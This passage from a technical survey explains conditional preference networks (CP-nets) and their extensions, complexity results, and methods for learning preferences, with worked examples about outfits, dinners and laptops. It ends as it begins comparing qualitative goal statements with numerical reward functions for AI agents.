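Unlike Dubois and his colleagues, Lin distinguishes being indifferent between two actions from being unable to compare them. When everyday reasoning cannot compare them, it offers no guidance, and the agent may want to turn to expected utility, or choose arbitrarily to save time. Lin's agent can use plain beliefs for routine decisions and keep numerical calculation for the rest. But it needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities and the stakes to know which decisions are routine.

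## Conditional preference networks

Boutilier's later work on preferences left out likelihood. In 1999, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduced the conditional preference network, or CP-net, in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*. A CP-net is a graph that shows which of a user's preferences depend on which variables. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues gave the full account in *CP-nets* (2004), where they assume that the agent knows the current state and that every action has one known outcome. A CP-net therefore has no normality ordering or default rules, and it can't help an agent decide whether to risk running across the freeway. The agent can use it only to find the best outcome or to tell which of two outcomes is better.

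The preferences in a CP-net hold all else being equal, as Wellman and Doyle's goals do. Boutilier had objected that very few goals hold in every context, and a CP-net meets this objection by letting the user state the context in which each preference holds. It also organises the preferences by the variable each one is about and the variables it depends on, which makes some questions quick to answer.

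### Parents and preference tables

For each variable, the user names the other variables that affect their preference over its values. These are the variable's parents, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable. The user then fills in a conditional preference table with one row for every combination of the parents' values. Each row ranks the variable's own values from best to worst.

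Boutilier's firm, for example, could treat delivery as a variable with two parents: whether the account is overdue and whether the customer is important. The table has four rows, and the firm prefers to deliver in all of them except the row for an ordinary customer with an overdue account, where it prefers to withhold. The exception has its own row, so no statement has to override another. But the firm has to fill in every row, and ten such parents would require 1,024.

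In choosing the parents, the user makes a claim about their own preferences, which Boutilier and colleagues call conditional preferential independence. Let X be a variable, Z its parents and Y all the remaining variables. The claim is that for all values x₁ and x₂ of X, y₁ and y₂ of Y, and z of Z,

(x₁, y₁, z) ≽ (x₂, y₁, z) exactly when (x₁, y₂, z) ≽ (x₂, y₂, z).

Once X's parents have their values, no change in the other variables can reverse the preference over X. A variable can't be its own parent, so the user can't write a condition that mentions the thing desired. This restriction rules out the problem Tan and Pearl's system had with "if you bring me coffee or tea, I want coffee".

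A ranking of outcomes satisfies a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table, whatever values the variables outside that row take. The CP-net implies that one outcome is better than another if the first ranks higher in every ranking that satisfies the net. If the first ranks higher in some of these rankings and lower in others, the two outcomes are incomparable.

If the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, at least one ranking satisfies the CP-net. We can build one by choosing a variable with no parents and putting all the outcomes with its best value first, then those with its next-best value, and so on. We then order each group by the remaining variables in the same way.

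The tables can be much smaller than a ranking of all outcomes. Twenty yes/no variables with at most three parents each need at most 20 × 2³ = 160 rows, while a ranking would list 1,048,576 outcomes. But the tables stay small only if each variable has few parents. If the preference over one variable depended on all nineteen others, its table alone would have 524,288 rows.

### Dressing for the evening

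In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a person is choosing a jacket, trousers and a shirt. The person prefers black to white for both the jacket and the trousers. If the two match, the person prefers a red shirt, because a white one would look colourless. If they don't match, the person prefers a white shirt, because a red one would look flashy.

| Variable | Parents | Jacket and trousers | Preference |
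|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | none | any | black over white |
| trousers | none | any | black over white |
| shirt | jacket, trousers | both black | red over white |
| shirt | jacket, trousers | both white | red over white |
| shirt | jacket, trousers | black jacket, white trousers | white over red |
| shirt | jacket, trousers | white jacket, black trousers | white over red |

An improving flip changes one variable's value to one ranked higher in the relevant row. There are twelve improving flips among the eight possible outfits.

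| Jacket | Trousers | Shirt | Improving flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | white | black jacket; black trousers; red shirt |
| white | white | red | black jacket; black trousers |
| black | white | red | black trousers; white shirt |
| white | black | red | black jacket; white shirt |
| black | white | white | black trousers |
| white | black | white | black jacket |
| black | black | white | red shirt |
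| black | black | red | none |

The outfit in the last row is the best, because a chain of improving flips leads to it from every other outfit. For example, someone dressed entirely in white can change to a black jacket, then black trousers, then a red shirt. The all-white outfit is the worst.

A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is incomparable with a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Changing the first outfit into the second requires switching the jacket from black to white, and the reverse requires switching the trousers from black to white. Neither switch is ever an improvement. Three other pairs are incomparable for the same reason, and the network orders the remaining 24 of the 28 pairs. Exactly six rankings without ties satisfy the network.

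Three unconditional preferences would order only 19 pairs of outfits. If the person always preferred a red shirt, a white jacket with black trousers and a red shirt would be incomparable with a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, because the first outfit would have the better shirt and the second the better jacket. With the conditional preference, the second outfit is better, because the person improves the first by changing to a white shirt and improves it again by changing to a black jacket.

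### Why a parent's preference counts for more

The extra comparisons come from a priority that the user never states. Consider two outfits with black trousers and a white shirt. With a white jacket, the outfit violates only the preference about jackets, because a white shirt is preferred with a mismatched suit. With a black jacket, it violates only the preference about shirts. The outfits differ only in the jacket, and the jacket's preference table ranks black higher, so the outfit with the black jacket is preferred. Changing the jacket makes the shirt wrong, but this doesn't count against the change, because the comparison only requires the shirt to stay the same, not to keep matching. Violating the preference over a parent (here, the jacket) is therefore worse than violating the preference over its child (the shirt).

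This priority does not always decide between one violation higher in the graph and several lower down. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. The diner prefers fish soup before meat but, to avoid two fish courses, vegetable soup before fish. The diner also prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. A menu of vegetable soup, meat and white wine violates the soup and wine preferences, while a menu of vegetable soup, fish and red wine violates only the main course preference. No chain of improving flips connects the two menus, so they are incomparable.

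Users may not expect the priority. Someone who draws an arrow from the jacket to the shirt may mean only that the shirt should suit the jacket. With the tables above, the arrow also commits them to wearing a black jacket even when a white one would suit the shirt better. If they would rather wear the white jacket in that case, their preference over jackets depends on the shirt, so the graph needs a second arrow from the shirt to the jacket, which makes it cyclic.

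### Finding the best outcome

To find the best outcome in an acyclic network, the agent works through the variables from parents to children and assigns each one its best value given the values already chosen. *CP-nets* calls this a forward sweep. It takes time proportional to the number of variables, not counting the time to look up the rows.

The agent can also fix some variables in advance. If the black jacket is at the cleaner's, the agent sets the jacket to white, then chooses black trousers and a white shirt. The result is the best outcome that fits the fixed values. This is because changing the free variables of any other such outcome to the sweep's choices, in the same order, always ends at this result. Each change either improves the outcome or leaves it as it was.

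Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses the sweep to display medical records. A doctor's preferences about six items, including a CT scan, X-rays and notes, take up 13 lines in the tables and cover 432 possible displays. At first the system hides the CT scan and shows a processed version of the latest X-ray. If the viewer zooms in on part of the scan, the system fixes that choice, sweeps again, and shows the plain X-ray with a summary of the notes. If the viewer then hides the X-ray, the system also hides an older X-ray and shows the older notes.

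The sweep would also work for Boutilier's office robot, which, if it rains, should bring tea and turn up the heating. Rain would be a parent of both the drink and the thermostat setting. But the robot would have to know whether it was raining, and the designer would have to specify which variables the robot cannot change, because a CP-net doesn't represent what the robot expects or what it can do.

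Constraints that link several variables are harder to handle. Suppose only one of the two black garments is clean. The agent can't express this by fixing a single variable, and the sweep would choose both. The best outfits available are the incomparable pair from the example, each with one black garment and a white shirt. To find them, the agent has to compare outfits.

### Putting outcomes in order

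For some purposes, the agent does not need to know which of two outcomes is better, only which it can safely put first. A shop that lists its products for a customer, for instance, should avoid putting a worse product above a better one, but it can list incomparable products in either order. Boutilier and colleagues call the question whether one outcome can come first an ordering query. In an acyclic network with complete tables, an agent can order any pair as follows:

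1. Mark every variable on which the two outcomes differ, provided that they agree on all its ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on).
2. If one outcome has the better value on every marked variable, put that outcome first.
3. If each outcome is better on at least one marked variable, the two are incomparable and either can go first.

Comparing two outcomes this way takes time proportional to the number of variables, n. The agent can sort m outcomes by comparing every pair, which takes time proportional to nm². Boutilier and colleagues prove that the results can't form a loop, with A before B, B before C and C before A, which would make the method fail.

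As with McGeachie and Doyle's topological sort, a product's position in the list is not evidence that the customer prefers it to the products below it. In the dinner example, the two menus differ first on the main course, so the procedure puts the meat menu ahead of the fish menu, although the two are incomparable.

### Searching for a chain of flips

A dominance query asks whether the network implies that one given outcome is better than another. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network the answer is yes exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the worse outcome to the better one. Finding such a chain is a classical planning problem in which the worse outcome is the initial state and the better one is the goal. Each improving flip is an action whose preconditions are the current values of the flipped variable and its parents.

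The search can reach dead ends, and the agent then has to go back and try a different flip. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. If it first changes the trousers to black, it can never change them back. If it changes the jacket first and then the shirt, it reaches its target in two flips.

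Boutilier and colleagues suggest several ways to shorten the search. Before searching, the agent can check each variable separately and rule out values that no chain could use. If the target outfit has white trousers and the starting outfit has black ones, this check alone shows that the answer is no. During the search, the agent can leave the variables at the bottom of the graph alone once they all have their target values. No other variable depends on them, so changing them again would not help.

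The agent can avoid dead ends if all the variables are yes/no and the graph is a tree, in which each variable has at most one parent. It starts from the supposedly worse outcome and repeatedly removes any variable at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. When it can remove no more, it flips a variable that it can improve and that has no improvable variable below it. It repeats these two steps until it has removed every variable, in which case the answer is yes, or until no flip is possible, in which case the answer is no.

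This takes time proportional to n² at most, and no method that writes out the whole chain can do better in the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues describe a network of five variables in a line. Two of its outcomes differ on only three variables, but the only chain between them has nine flips, because some variables have to change and change back so that others can improve. A similar network with 21 variables needs 121 flips. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) cites a later result that a dominance query on a tree takes only linear time. Both results hold because an agent can establish that a chain exists without listing every flip.

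### What a cycle can do

A network with a cycle may be inconsistent, meaning that no ranking satisfies it. Suppose someone wants their tie to match their shirt but their shirt to contrast with their tie. If both are red, changing the shirt to blue is an improvement. It is then an improvement to change the tie to blue, then the shirt to red, and then the tie to red. These changes lead back to the original outfit, so the network implies that every outfit is better than itself, and an agent that kept making improvements would never settle on one.

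Other cycles leave the preferences consistent. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) describes a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Each choice depends on the other. The two matched meals are both better than either mismatched meal, but are incomparable with each other. No acyclic network produces the same ordering. The forward sweep does not work here, because neither variable comes first and there is no single best meal.

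A diner might try to avoid the cycle by saying that they are indifferent between meat and fish but want the wine to match. In a CP-net, this is a contradiction, because indifference between the dishes means indifference with the wine held fixed. Meat with red wine is better than meat with white wine, which is exactly as good as fish with white wine. Fish with white wine is better than fish with red wine, which is exactly as good as meat with red wine. Meat with red wine would therefore be better than itself. With the wine fixed, this diner is not indifferent, since they prefer the dish that matches it. *CP-nets* allows indifference between two values of a variable only if the preferences over its children are the same for both.

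Boutilier and colleagues restricted most of their work to acyclic networks. They found it difficult to think of natural cyclic ones, because a cycle implies that all its variables are equally important. A user can also make a cyclic network acyclic by merging the variables in the cycle. The diner, for example, could have a single variable for the whole meal, with four values to rank. But merging ten yes/no variables would produce one variable with 1,024 values to rank, which the tables are meant to avoid.

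Goldsmith and colleagues thought that acyclic networks were too limited to capture human preferences even in simple cases like the diner's. They pointed out that every preference relation is compatible with some CP-net if cycles are allowed, whereas acyclic networks with yes/no variables can accommodate only a tiny share of all possible rankings. But someone must check a cyclic network for consistency before an agent relies on it, and they proved that in general this is as hard as answering a dominance query.

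### How hard dominance queries are

The difficulty of a dominance query depends mostly on the shape of the graph. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. A computer can solve them with a modest amount of memory but may need an exponential amount of time.

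The first five rows below give results from *CP-nets* for yes/no variables with complete tables. The sixth comes from Goldsmith and colleagues.

| Graph | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree | at most quadratic time |
| Polytree (no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows), with a fixed limit on parents | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete, even with a low limit on parents |
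| Number of directed paths between any two variables at most polynomial in the size of the network | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Any graph, with or without cycles | PSPACE-complete, even if the network is consistent |

The evening-dress network is a polytree but not a tree, because the shirt has two parents. For a polytree with n variables and at most k parents each, the method Boutilier and colleagues cite takes time on the order of 2²ᵏn²ᵏ⁺³. With 20 variables and three parents, that is about 33 trillion steps. Searching the whole graph of outcomes would take far fewer steps, because the graph has about a million outcomes and ten million improving flips. The polynomial guarantee is useful only for networks with many more variables.

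The acyclic case is difficult to classify because some chains are very long. If a network of n variables has at most one path between any two of them, no variable has to flip more than n times. A chain then needs at most n² flips, and a computer can check it quickly, which puts this case in NP. But Domshlak had shown that if the number of parents is not limited, even the shortest chain in an acyclic network can be exponentially long. Reading such a chain would take too long, so Boutilier and colleagues could not say whether the general acyclic problem was in NP.

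*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) reports that in experiments on fairly small yes/no networks, the longest chain had (n + 1)²/4 flips, rounded down, which matches the five-variable and 21-variable examples. That length has not been proved to be a general limit, and exponentially long chains would exceed it. An agent that stopped searching there would sometimes answer no when the right answer was yes.

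Goldsmith and colleagues obtained their result by translating planning problems into CP-nets, the reverse of Boutilier's translation. They let the user write the condition for each preference as a logical formula instead of listing every row of a table, and they set no limit on the number of parents. The proof relies on both conditions, because half the variables in its networks depend on all the others, and complete tables would be exponentially larger than the formulas. These networks all contain cycles, so the proof does not show that acyclic networks are equally hard, although *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* describes the result as covering both kinds.

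Even in a network with cycles, an agent can easily find out whether any outcome is better than a given one by checking whether an improving flip is available. Comparing two particular outcomes is much harder (PSPACE-complete). If arbitrary constraints limit which outcomes are possible, and chains of improving flips may pass through impossible outcomes, then checking that no possible outcome is better than a given one is also PSPACE-complete.

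If the user leaves some rows of the tables blank, the forward sweep has to branch, and there may be exponentially many best outcomes, although the agent can still generate them quickly one at a time. The procedure for ordering a pair of outcomes no longer works in general, and Boutilier and colleagues suspected that no fast replacement exists. With three-valued variables and incomplete tables, the search for a chain of flips is not even in NP when the variables form a single line.

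Boutilier and colleagues left open in 2004 how hard dominance queries are for acyclic networks in general, and for variables with more than two values. In 2008, Goldsmith and colleagues did not know whether dominance and consistency remain PSPACE-complete when each variable has only a few parents, or when every condition is a simple conjunction such as "black jacket and white trousers". These cases matter in practice because a CP-net saves users effort only when its tables are small. Later work has looked for faster methods without settling the worst case. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), for example, splits a dominance query about an acyclic network into queries about smaller networks, and can sometimes answer "no" after a single check.

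## Extending and learning conditional preference networks

Each row of a CP-net compares outcomes that differ in one variable, which limits the trade-offs a user can express. For example, a shopper might be choosing a laptop with a low or high price and a blue or grey case. They prefer a low price to a high one and blue to grey, and they add that price matters more than colour. From best to worst, they rank the options as cheap and blue, cheap and grey, expensive and blue, and expensive and grey.

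No CP-net over these two variables implies that ranking. Four pairs of laptops differ in only one variable, and in those pairs the shopper prefers the low price in either colour and blue at either price. These preferences fill every row of the CP-net's tables, so only one set of preferences agrees with the shopper. It leaves the cheap grey laptop and the expensive blue one incomparable, because changing either into the other makes one variable worse.

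The network would have ranked all four laptops if the shopper's taste in colour had depended on price. If the shopper preferred blue when the laptop was cheap but grey when it was expensive, an arrow from price to colour would give the order cheap blue, cheap grey, expensive grey, expensive blue. A parent takes priority over its child only where the preference for the child's values changes with the parent, so a shopper whose taste in colour never changes can't use an arrow to put price first.

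### Importance links

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, added such statements to CP-nets and called the result a TCP-net, with a T for trade-offs. Variable X is more important than Y if

(x₁, y₁, w) ≻ (x₂, y₂, w) whenever the user prefers x₁ to x₂ given w,

for all values y₁ and y₂ of Y and every assignment w to the remaining variables. The definition requires that neither variable affect the preference over the other.

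The relative importance of two variables can also depend on a third. In one example, a smoker flying KLM by day cares more about a stop in Amsterdam than about business class. On a British Airways day flight, business class matters more, because it is hard to find anywhere to smoke at Heathrow.

The evening-dress network left four pairs of outfits incomparable. If the jacket matters more than the trousers, three of those pairs become comparable. The fourth pair remains incomparable. One outfit has a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the other has a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. They differ in all three variables, and the importance link directly compares only outfits with the same shirt.

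Importance links can make a set of reasonable-sounding preferences inconsistent. Consider a traveller who prefers a central hotel to an outlying one and breakfast to no breakfast. They would rather come by train if the hotel is central and by car if it is not. When they come by car, location matters more to them than breakfast, and when they come by train, breakfast matters more. Each outcome below is then better than the next:

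1. central hotel, no breakfast, train
2. central hotel, no breakfast, car
3. outlying hotel, breakfast, car
4. outlying hotel, breakfast, train

The fourth is better than the first, because breakfast matters more by train, so the preferences form a loop.

Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net is consistent if its arrows and importance links form no cycle under any values of the variables that importance depends on. For this test, they add an arrow from each of those variables to both variables whose relative importance it helps decide. The test is hard in general because finding values that create a cycle is NP-complete, even if each conditional link depends on only one variable. It becomes easy for yes/no variables if there are few potential cycles and each link depends on at most two variables.

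The forward sweep for CP-nets still finds the best outcome overall without any changes, since importance only matters when the user has to compromise. For cases where constraints rule out some outcomes, Brafman and colleagues give a search that takes the more important variables first. No other permitted outcome beats the first one it reaches, so an agent that needs only one answer can stop there without comparing outcomes.

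When variables have more than two values, saying that one matters more than another is a very strong claim. "Departure time matters more than airline" means that the slightest improvement in time justifies switching to the worst airline. A traveller might be willing to switch airlines for a better time, but only among their three favourites. To say so, they would have to merge the two variables and rank the combinations. Merging variables would also let the laptop shopper state their ranking in an ordinary CP-net.

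### Freeing variables from "all else equal"

Nic Wilson generalised the rows themselves. In his conditional preference theories, a statement has the form "given u, prefer x₁ to x₂, whatever happens to W", where W is a set of variables that the user frees from the "all else being equal" clause. It means that

(u, x₁, w₁, t) ≻ (u, x₂, w₂, t)

for all values w₁ and w₂ of the freed variables and every assignment t to the rest. If W is empty, this is an ordinary CP-net row. The laptop shopper can say "low price over high, whatever happens to colour", which puts the cheap grey laptop above the dear blue one.

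Letting more variables vary in a statement settles more comparisons. "A black jacket over a white one, whatever happens to the trousers and shirt" orders the last pair of outfits, so all eight are now ranked. But it also means the person prefers any outfit with a black jacket, even one with white trousers and a flashy red shirt, to every outfit with a white jacket. Statements can also conflict. If the shopper also says "blue over grey, whatever happens to price", the cheap grey laptop is both better and worse than the expensive blue one. Every CP-net is a special case of such a theory, so dominance queries are at least as hard as for CP-nets.

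### Numerical tables

Numbers remove the difficulty of comparing outcomes. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, replace each row's ranking with utilities. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each variable's table:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁, parents of X₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ, parents of Xₙ)

The agent answers a dominance query by computing two sums and comparing them, so it does not need to search for a chain of flips. It can also calculate expected utility, which a CP-net does not allow.

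If, in the evening dress example, a black jacket adds 4 to an outfit's utility, black trousers add 2 and the preferred shirt colour adds 1, the eight outfits have utilities from 0 to 7. The outfit with a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt has utility 4, and the one with a white jacket, black trousers and the preferred shirt colour has utility 3. If the black jacket adds only 2.5, the first outfit's utility falls to 2.5 and the second ranks higher, although the jacket still matters more than the trousers.

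| What the person states | Pairs ordered, out of 28 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| the CP-net | 24 | some trade-offs stay open |
| CP-net, and the jacket matters more than the trousers | 27 | consistency can be hard to check |
| CP-net, and a black jacket whatever the trousers and shirt | 28 | no compromise over the jacket |
| utilities of 4, 2 and 1 | 28 | someone has to supply the numbers |

For the graph to remain a valid CP-net, changing a variable to a better value must also gain at least as much as its children could lose. If the black jacket added only 0.5, the person would prefer it with white trousers and a white shirt but not with white trousers and a red shirt, so the preference over jackets would depend on the shirt. The number of tests needed to check this condition is exponential in the size of a variable's "extended family", which includes its parents, its children and its children's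 other parents. A quicker test checks that the smallest gap in a variable's table is at least the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables, but it rejects some valid networks.

Some utility functions fail the condition whichever way the user draws the arrows. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give an example in which the two matched combinations have values of 9 and 8 and the mismatched ones have values of 1 and 2. This function represents the preferences of the diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish. The solution is again to merge the variables.

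Users do not have to supply every number in advance. *UCP-Networks* rescales each row to run from 0 to 1 and treats the weights of the rows as unknowns. Each answer from the user puts a linear constraint on the weights, and the system can stop asking questions once it has found a choice guaranteed to be close to the best. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, lets users combine "all else being equal" preferences with rough rates of exchange, such as "colour is five times as important as price", which means that utility rises five times as fast with improvements in colour as with improvements in price. In one of his examples, a shopper prefers a 3 GHz laptop at $1,500 to a 3.4 GHz one at $2,000. If utility rises with speed and falls with price, each at a constant rate, then each extra 0.1 GHz is worth less than $125 to this shopper.

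### Can priorities replace the network?

A CP-net treats violating a parent's preference as worse than violating a child's, so one might try to replace the network with a list of prioritised goals. Possibilistic logic can express such a list because it attaches a priority to each logical formula. *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois, Prade and Touazi, 2013) examines earlier claims that this translation is exact.

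The translation turns each variable's table into one goal and gives it a symbolic, not numerical, priority. The only constraint is that a parent's goal has a higher priority than its children's. An agent then compares two outcomes by the goals they violate. Dubois, Prade and Touazi tried three ways of doing so on three small networks. The minimum rule compares only the most serious violations. Leximin first cancels the violations that both outcomes share, then compares the most serious ones left. Symmetric Pareto prefers an outcome if the violations can be paired so that it does at least as well in every pair and better in at least one.

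| Network | Minimum | Symmetric Pareto | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| two parents, one child | fails | exact | exact |
| one parent, two children | fails | fails | exact |
| chain of three variables | fails | exact | fails |

The orderings in the two lower rows differ from the CP-net in opposite ways, since leximin can add rankings and symmetric Pareto can miss them. In the earlier dinner example, where the soup depends on the main course and the wine on the soup, the CP-net leaves a meat menu with the wrong soup and wine incomparable with a fish menu that gets both right. Leximin ranks the meat menu higher because its violations have lower priority. If the soup and wine both depend directly on the main course, a meat menu that gets both wrong can have the same soup and wine as a fish menu that gets both right. The CP-net then ranks the meat menu higher, but symmetric Pareto doesn't, because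 it can't weigh one serious violation against two lesser ones.

Both networks involve comparing an outcome that violates one high-priority goal with an outcome that violates two lower-priority ones, but the comparison has a different result in each CP-net. This is because the CP-net's ordering depends on which outcomes are a single flip apart, and the list of violations doesn't include that information. Dubois, Prade and Touazi conclude that the translation is exact only for certain shapes of graph. For the rest, they show how to bound the CP-net's ordering from above and below.

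### Uncertain preferences

All these extensions assume that the user's preferences are known. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption by attaching a probability to each possible ranking in each row. The resulting PCP-net defines a probability distribution over CP-nets with the same graph, instead of ranking outcomes. The ranking in each row is drawn independently of the others.

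The probabilities can describe a population or one person. A shop might have a full CP-net for each past customer, or one or two choices from each of thousands of customers, such as the colour each picked after fixing the other features of a car. In both cases, a row records the share of customers with each preference. For one person, the probabilities represent noise in their answers or in the preferences themselves, as when someone "most often" wants parmesan with pasta bolognese.

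For the laptops, let price be the parent of colour, and let the probabilities be:

- r = 0.9 that a low price beats a high one
- p = 0.7 that blue beats grey when the laptop is cheap
- q = 0.4 that blue beats grey when it is dear

How likely is it that a cheap blue laptop beats a dear grey one? A chain from the better laptop to the worse has to raise the price, so low must beat high. It also has to change blue to grey, either before the price rises or afterwards, so blue must beat grey in at least one of the two rows. The probability is

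r × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.738

By the same reasoning, the expensive grey laptop beats the cheap blue one with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.072. In the remaining 19% of draws, the two are incomparable. The 0.738 is therefore the probability that the preferences rank the cheap blue laptop higher, which may differ from the probability that a customer would buy it.

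Drawing rows independently can misdescribe a population. Suppose every customer prefers a low price, half want blue at any price and half want grey at any price. Each colour row then has a probability of 0.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 that the cheap blue laptop beats the expensive grey one. The correct probability is 0.5, because the cheap blue laptop beats the other only for customers who want blue. The formula's result is too high because independent draws include customers whose taste in colour changes with price, and this population has none. Bigot and colleagues prove that this error does not arise when two outcomes differ in only one variable, because the answer then depends on a single row. For other pairs, they suggest modelling the links between rows with a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies.

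For a tree-shaped network of n variables, the method Bigot and colleagues propose for calculating these probabilities takes time on the order of 2^(2k²) × n, where k is the number of variables on which the outcomes differ. The first factor grows from 256 for two differences to about 4.3 billion for four. With up to four parents per variable, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem, even in an acyclic graph.

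The probability that an outcome is best is much easier to find, because the agent only has to multiply the relevant entries. The cheap blue laptop is best with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. However, picking the most likely value of each variable in turn can miss the outcome most likely to be best. For example, 60% of people might prefer a cheap laptop and 40% an expensive one. If people split evenly on the colour of a cheap laptop but all want an expensive one in blue, the expensive blue laptop is best for 40% of them and each cheap one for only 30%. When the graph is a tree, an agent can find the outcome most likely to be best in linear time by working from the bottom of the graph to the top.

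### Learning from questions

If the graph is known, a system can learn a CP-net with two-valued variables by asking one question per row of its preference tables. Six questions are enough for the evening dress example. One of them is "With a black jacket and white trousers, would you rather wear a red shirt or a white one?"

Finding the parents is harder, and the best clue is a reversal. If a user prefers a red shirt to a white one in one situation and white to red in another, at least one variable that differs between the situations must be a parent of the shirt variable. The system can switch half of the differing variables, ask again, and keep the half that produces the reversal. Repeating this identifies a parent among nineteen candidates in at most five questions.

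But the system first needs a reversal, and if a variable can have any number of parents, the only exception to a preference could lie in any of the 524,288 settings of nineteen other variables. In 2009, Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini studied a learner that can ask two kinds of question. A membership query asks the user to compare two outcomes. An equivalence query proposes a whole CP-net, which the user either accepts or refutes with a counterexample. They proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently. When the learner can use both kinds, and the two outcomes in each example differ in one variable, the number of questions grows with the size of the target network but only logarithmically with the total number of variables. Few users would inspect a whole network, but a system could get its counterexamples when users reject its recommendations.

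Knowledge of causes might also reduce the number of arrows to consider. CP-nets and related graphs record whatever dependencies a person's preferences have. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) instead proposes independencies that preferences should have, given what the person knows about causes. Fixing a variable's parents in a CP-net makes the preference over that variable independent of everything else, whereas the paper argues that fixing its children does this in a causal graph. For example, a medicine's value might come entirely from its effects.

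### Learning from choices and noisy answers

A shop that only observes purchases can't choose which products its customers compare, and those products rarely differ in just one feature. Suppose a customer buys a cheap, grey, heavy laptop instead of an expensive, blue, light one. If the network has to imply every observed choice, and preferences are unconditional, the shop must conclude that the customer prefers grey to blue and heavy to light, even though the customer may have cared most about the price.

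A more reasonable requirement is that the network not contradict any choice. An unconditional network contradicts this choice only if the rejected laptop is better in all three respects. So the choice shows that the customer prefers low prices, or grey, or heavy laptops. Each purchase adds another "or" statement, and the shop has to find preferences that make all of them true. Since any list of such statements could arise from purchases, this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Fitting a network to choices is therefore hard even when no preference is conditional.

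Wrong answers make learning harder still. If a user answers correctly nine times in ten, a network with 160 rows will have about 16 wrong ones. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to four or five if the errors are independent, but takes 480 questions. Errors also create false parents, because two answers to effectively the same question will differ 18% of the time, and a system that treats each difference as a reversal will look for a variable to explain it. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* gives algorithms that need only membership queries and, under certain assumptions, still work when some answers are wrong.

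The same problem affects any test of whether people's preferences fit a CP-net. Since cyclic networks can fit any consistent ranking, the test is informative only if the researcher restricts the graph. Even then, a single reversal would not count against the network, because the person might have made a mistake or be indifferent between the options, or the network might be missing a parent variable such as the weather. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would have to repeat each comparison under controlled conditions. Bigot and colleagues support their probabilistic model with proofs and algorithms but do not test it on people's choices.

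### Language models as interpreters

Recent work uses large language models to reduce the number of questions by letting people describe their preferences in ordinary language. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. A language model acts as a go-between for each bidder, and a conventional learning algorithm estimates what the bidder would pay. In a test environment the researchers built, their best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many queries as conventional learning alone.

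*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) is about allocating courses to students. Each student describes in writing what they want, and a language model uses the description to answer comparison questions on their behalf. The model often made mistakes when prompted for an answer directly, especially if the description was long and mentioned many courses. It was more accurate when made to work through a structured series of steps. In the experiments, however, another language model wrote the students' descriptions from a known utility function. The results therefore measure how well the method recovers preferences that are already precise, and real students may not have such preferences or describe them as fully.

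Neither system learns a CP-net, nor does the system in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), which uses a language model to translate constraints and preferences into a program. A solver then runs the program to satisfy as many of the requirements as possible. The language models were unreliable at finding the best solution themselves but effective as translators, although solution quality varied with the problem's structure and the complexity of the preferences.

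A CP-net would suit the same division of labour. A language model could turn "a red shirt if the suit matches" into two rows of a table, and the forward sweep could find the best outfit. The user would have to check any rows for preferences they had not stated, because the model's plausible guesses would look the same in the table as stated preferences.

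## Stating what an AI system should try to achieve

Boutilier's 1994 paper starts from an artificial agent that acts for a user who has somehow told it what they want. Boutilier argued that a designer can't anticipate every user's needs, so the agent has to be able to accept instructions. Much of the research on software agents at the time was about learning users' preferences. He agreed that learning was vital, but pointed out that people don't want an agent that needs hundreds or thousands of trials before it becomes useful. He wanted users to be able to state their goals, along with any background preferences about how the agent should achieve them.

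Developers now often give an agent a numerical objective instead. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the agent a number after each step, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total.

### Statements and rewards

| What the user wants to convey | Qualitative statement | Numerical reward |
|---|---|---|
| a condition | "tea if it rains" | tea earns more than coffee on rainy days |
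| an exception | "deliver, but not if the account is overdue" | withholding earns more when the account is overdue |
| a fallback | "coffee, or failing that tea" | tea earns less than coffee but more than nothing |
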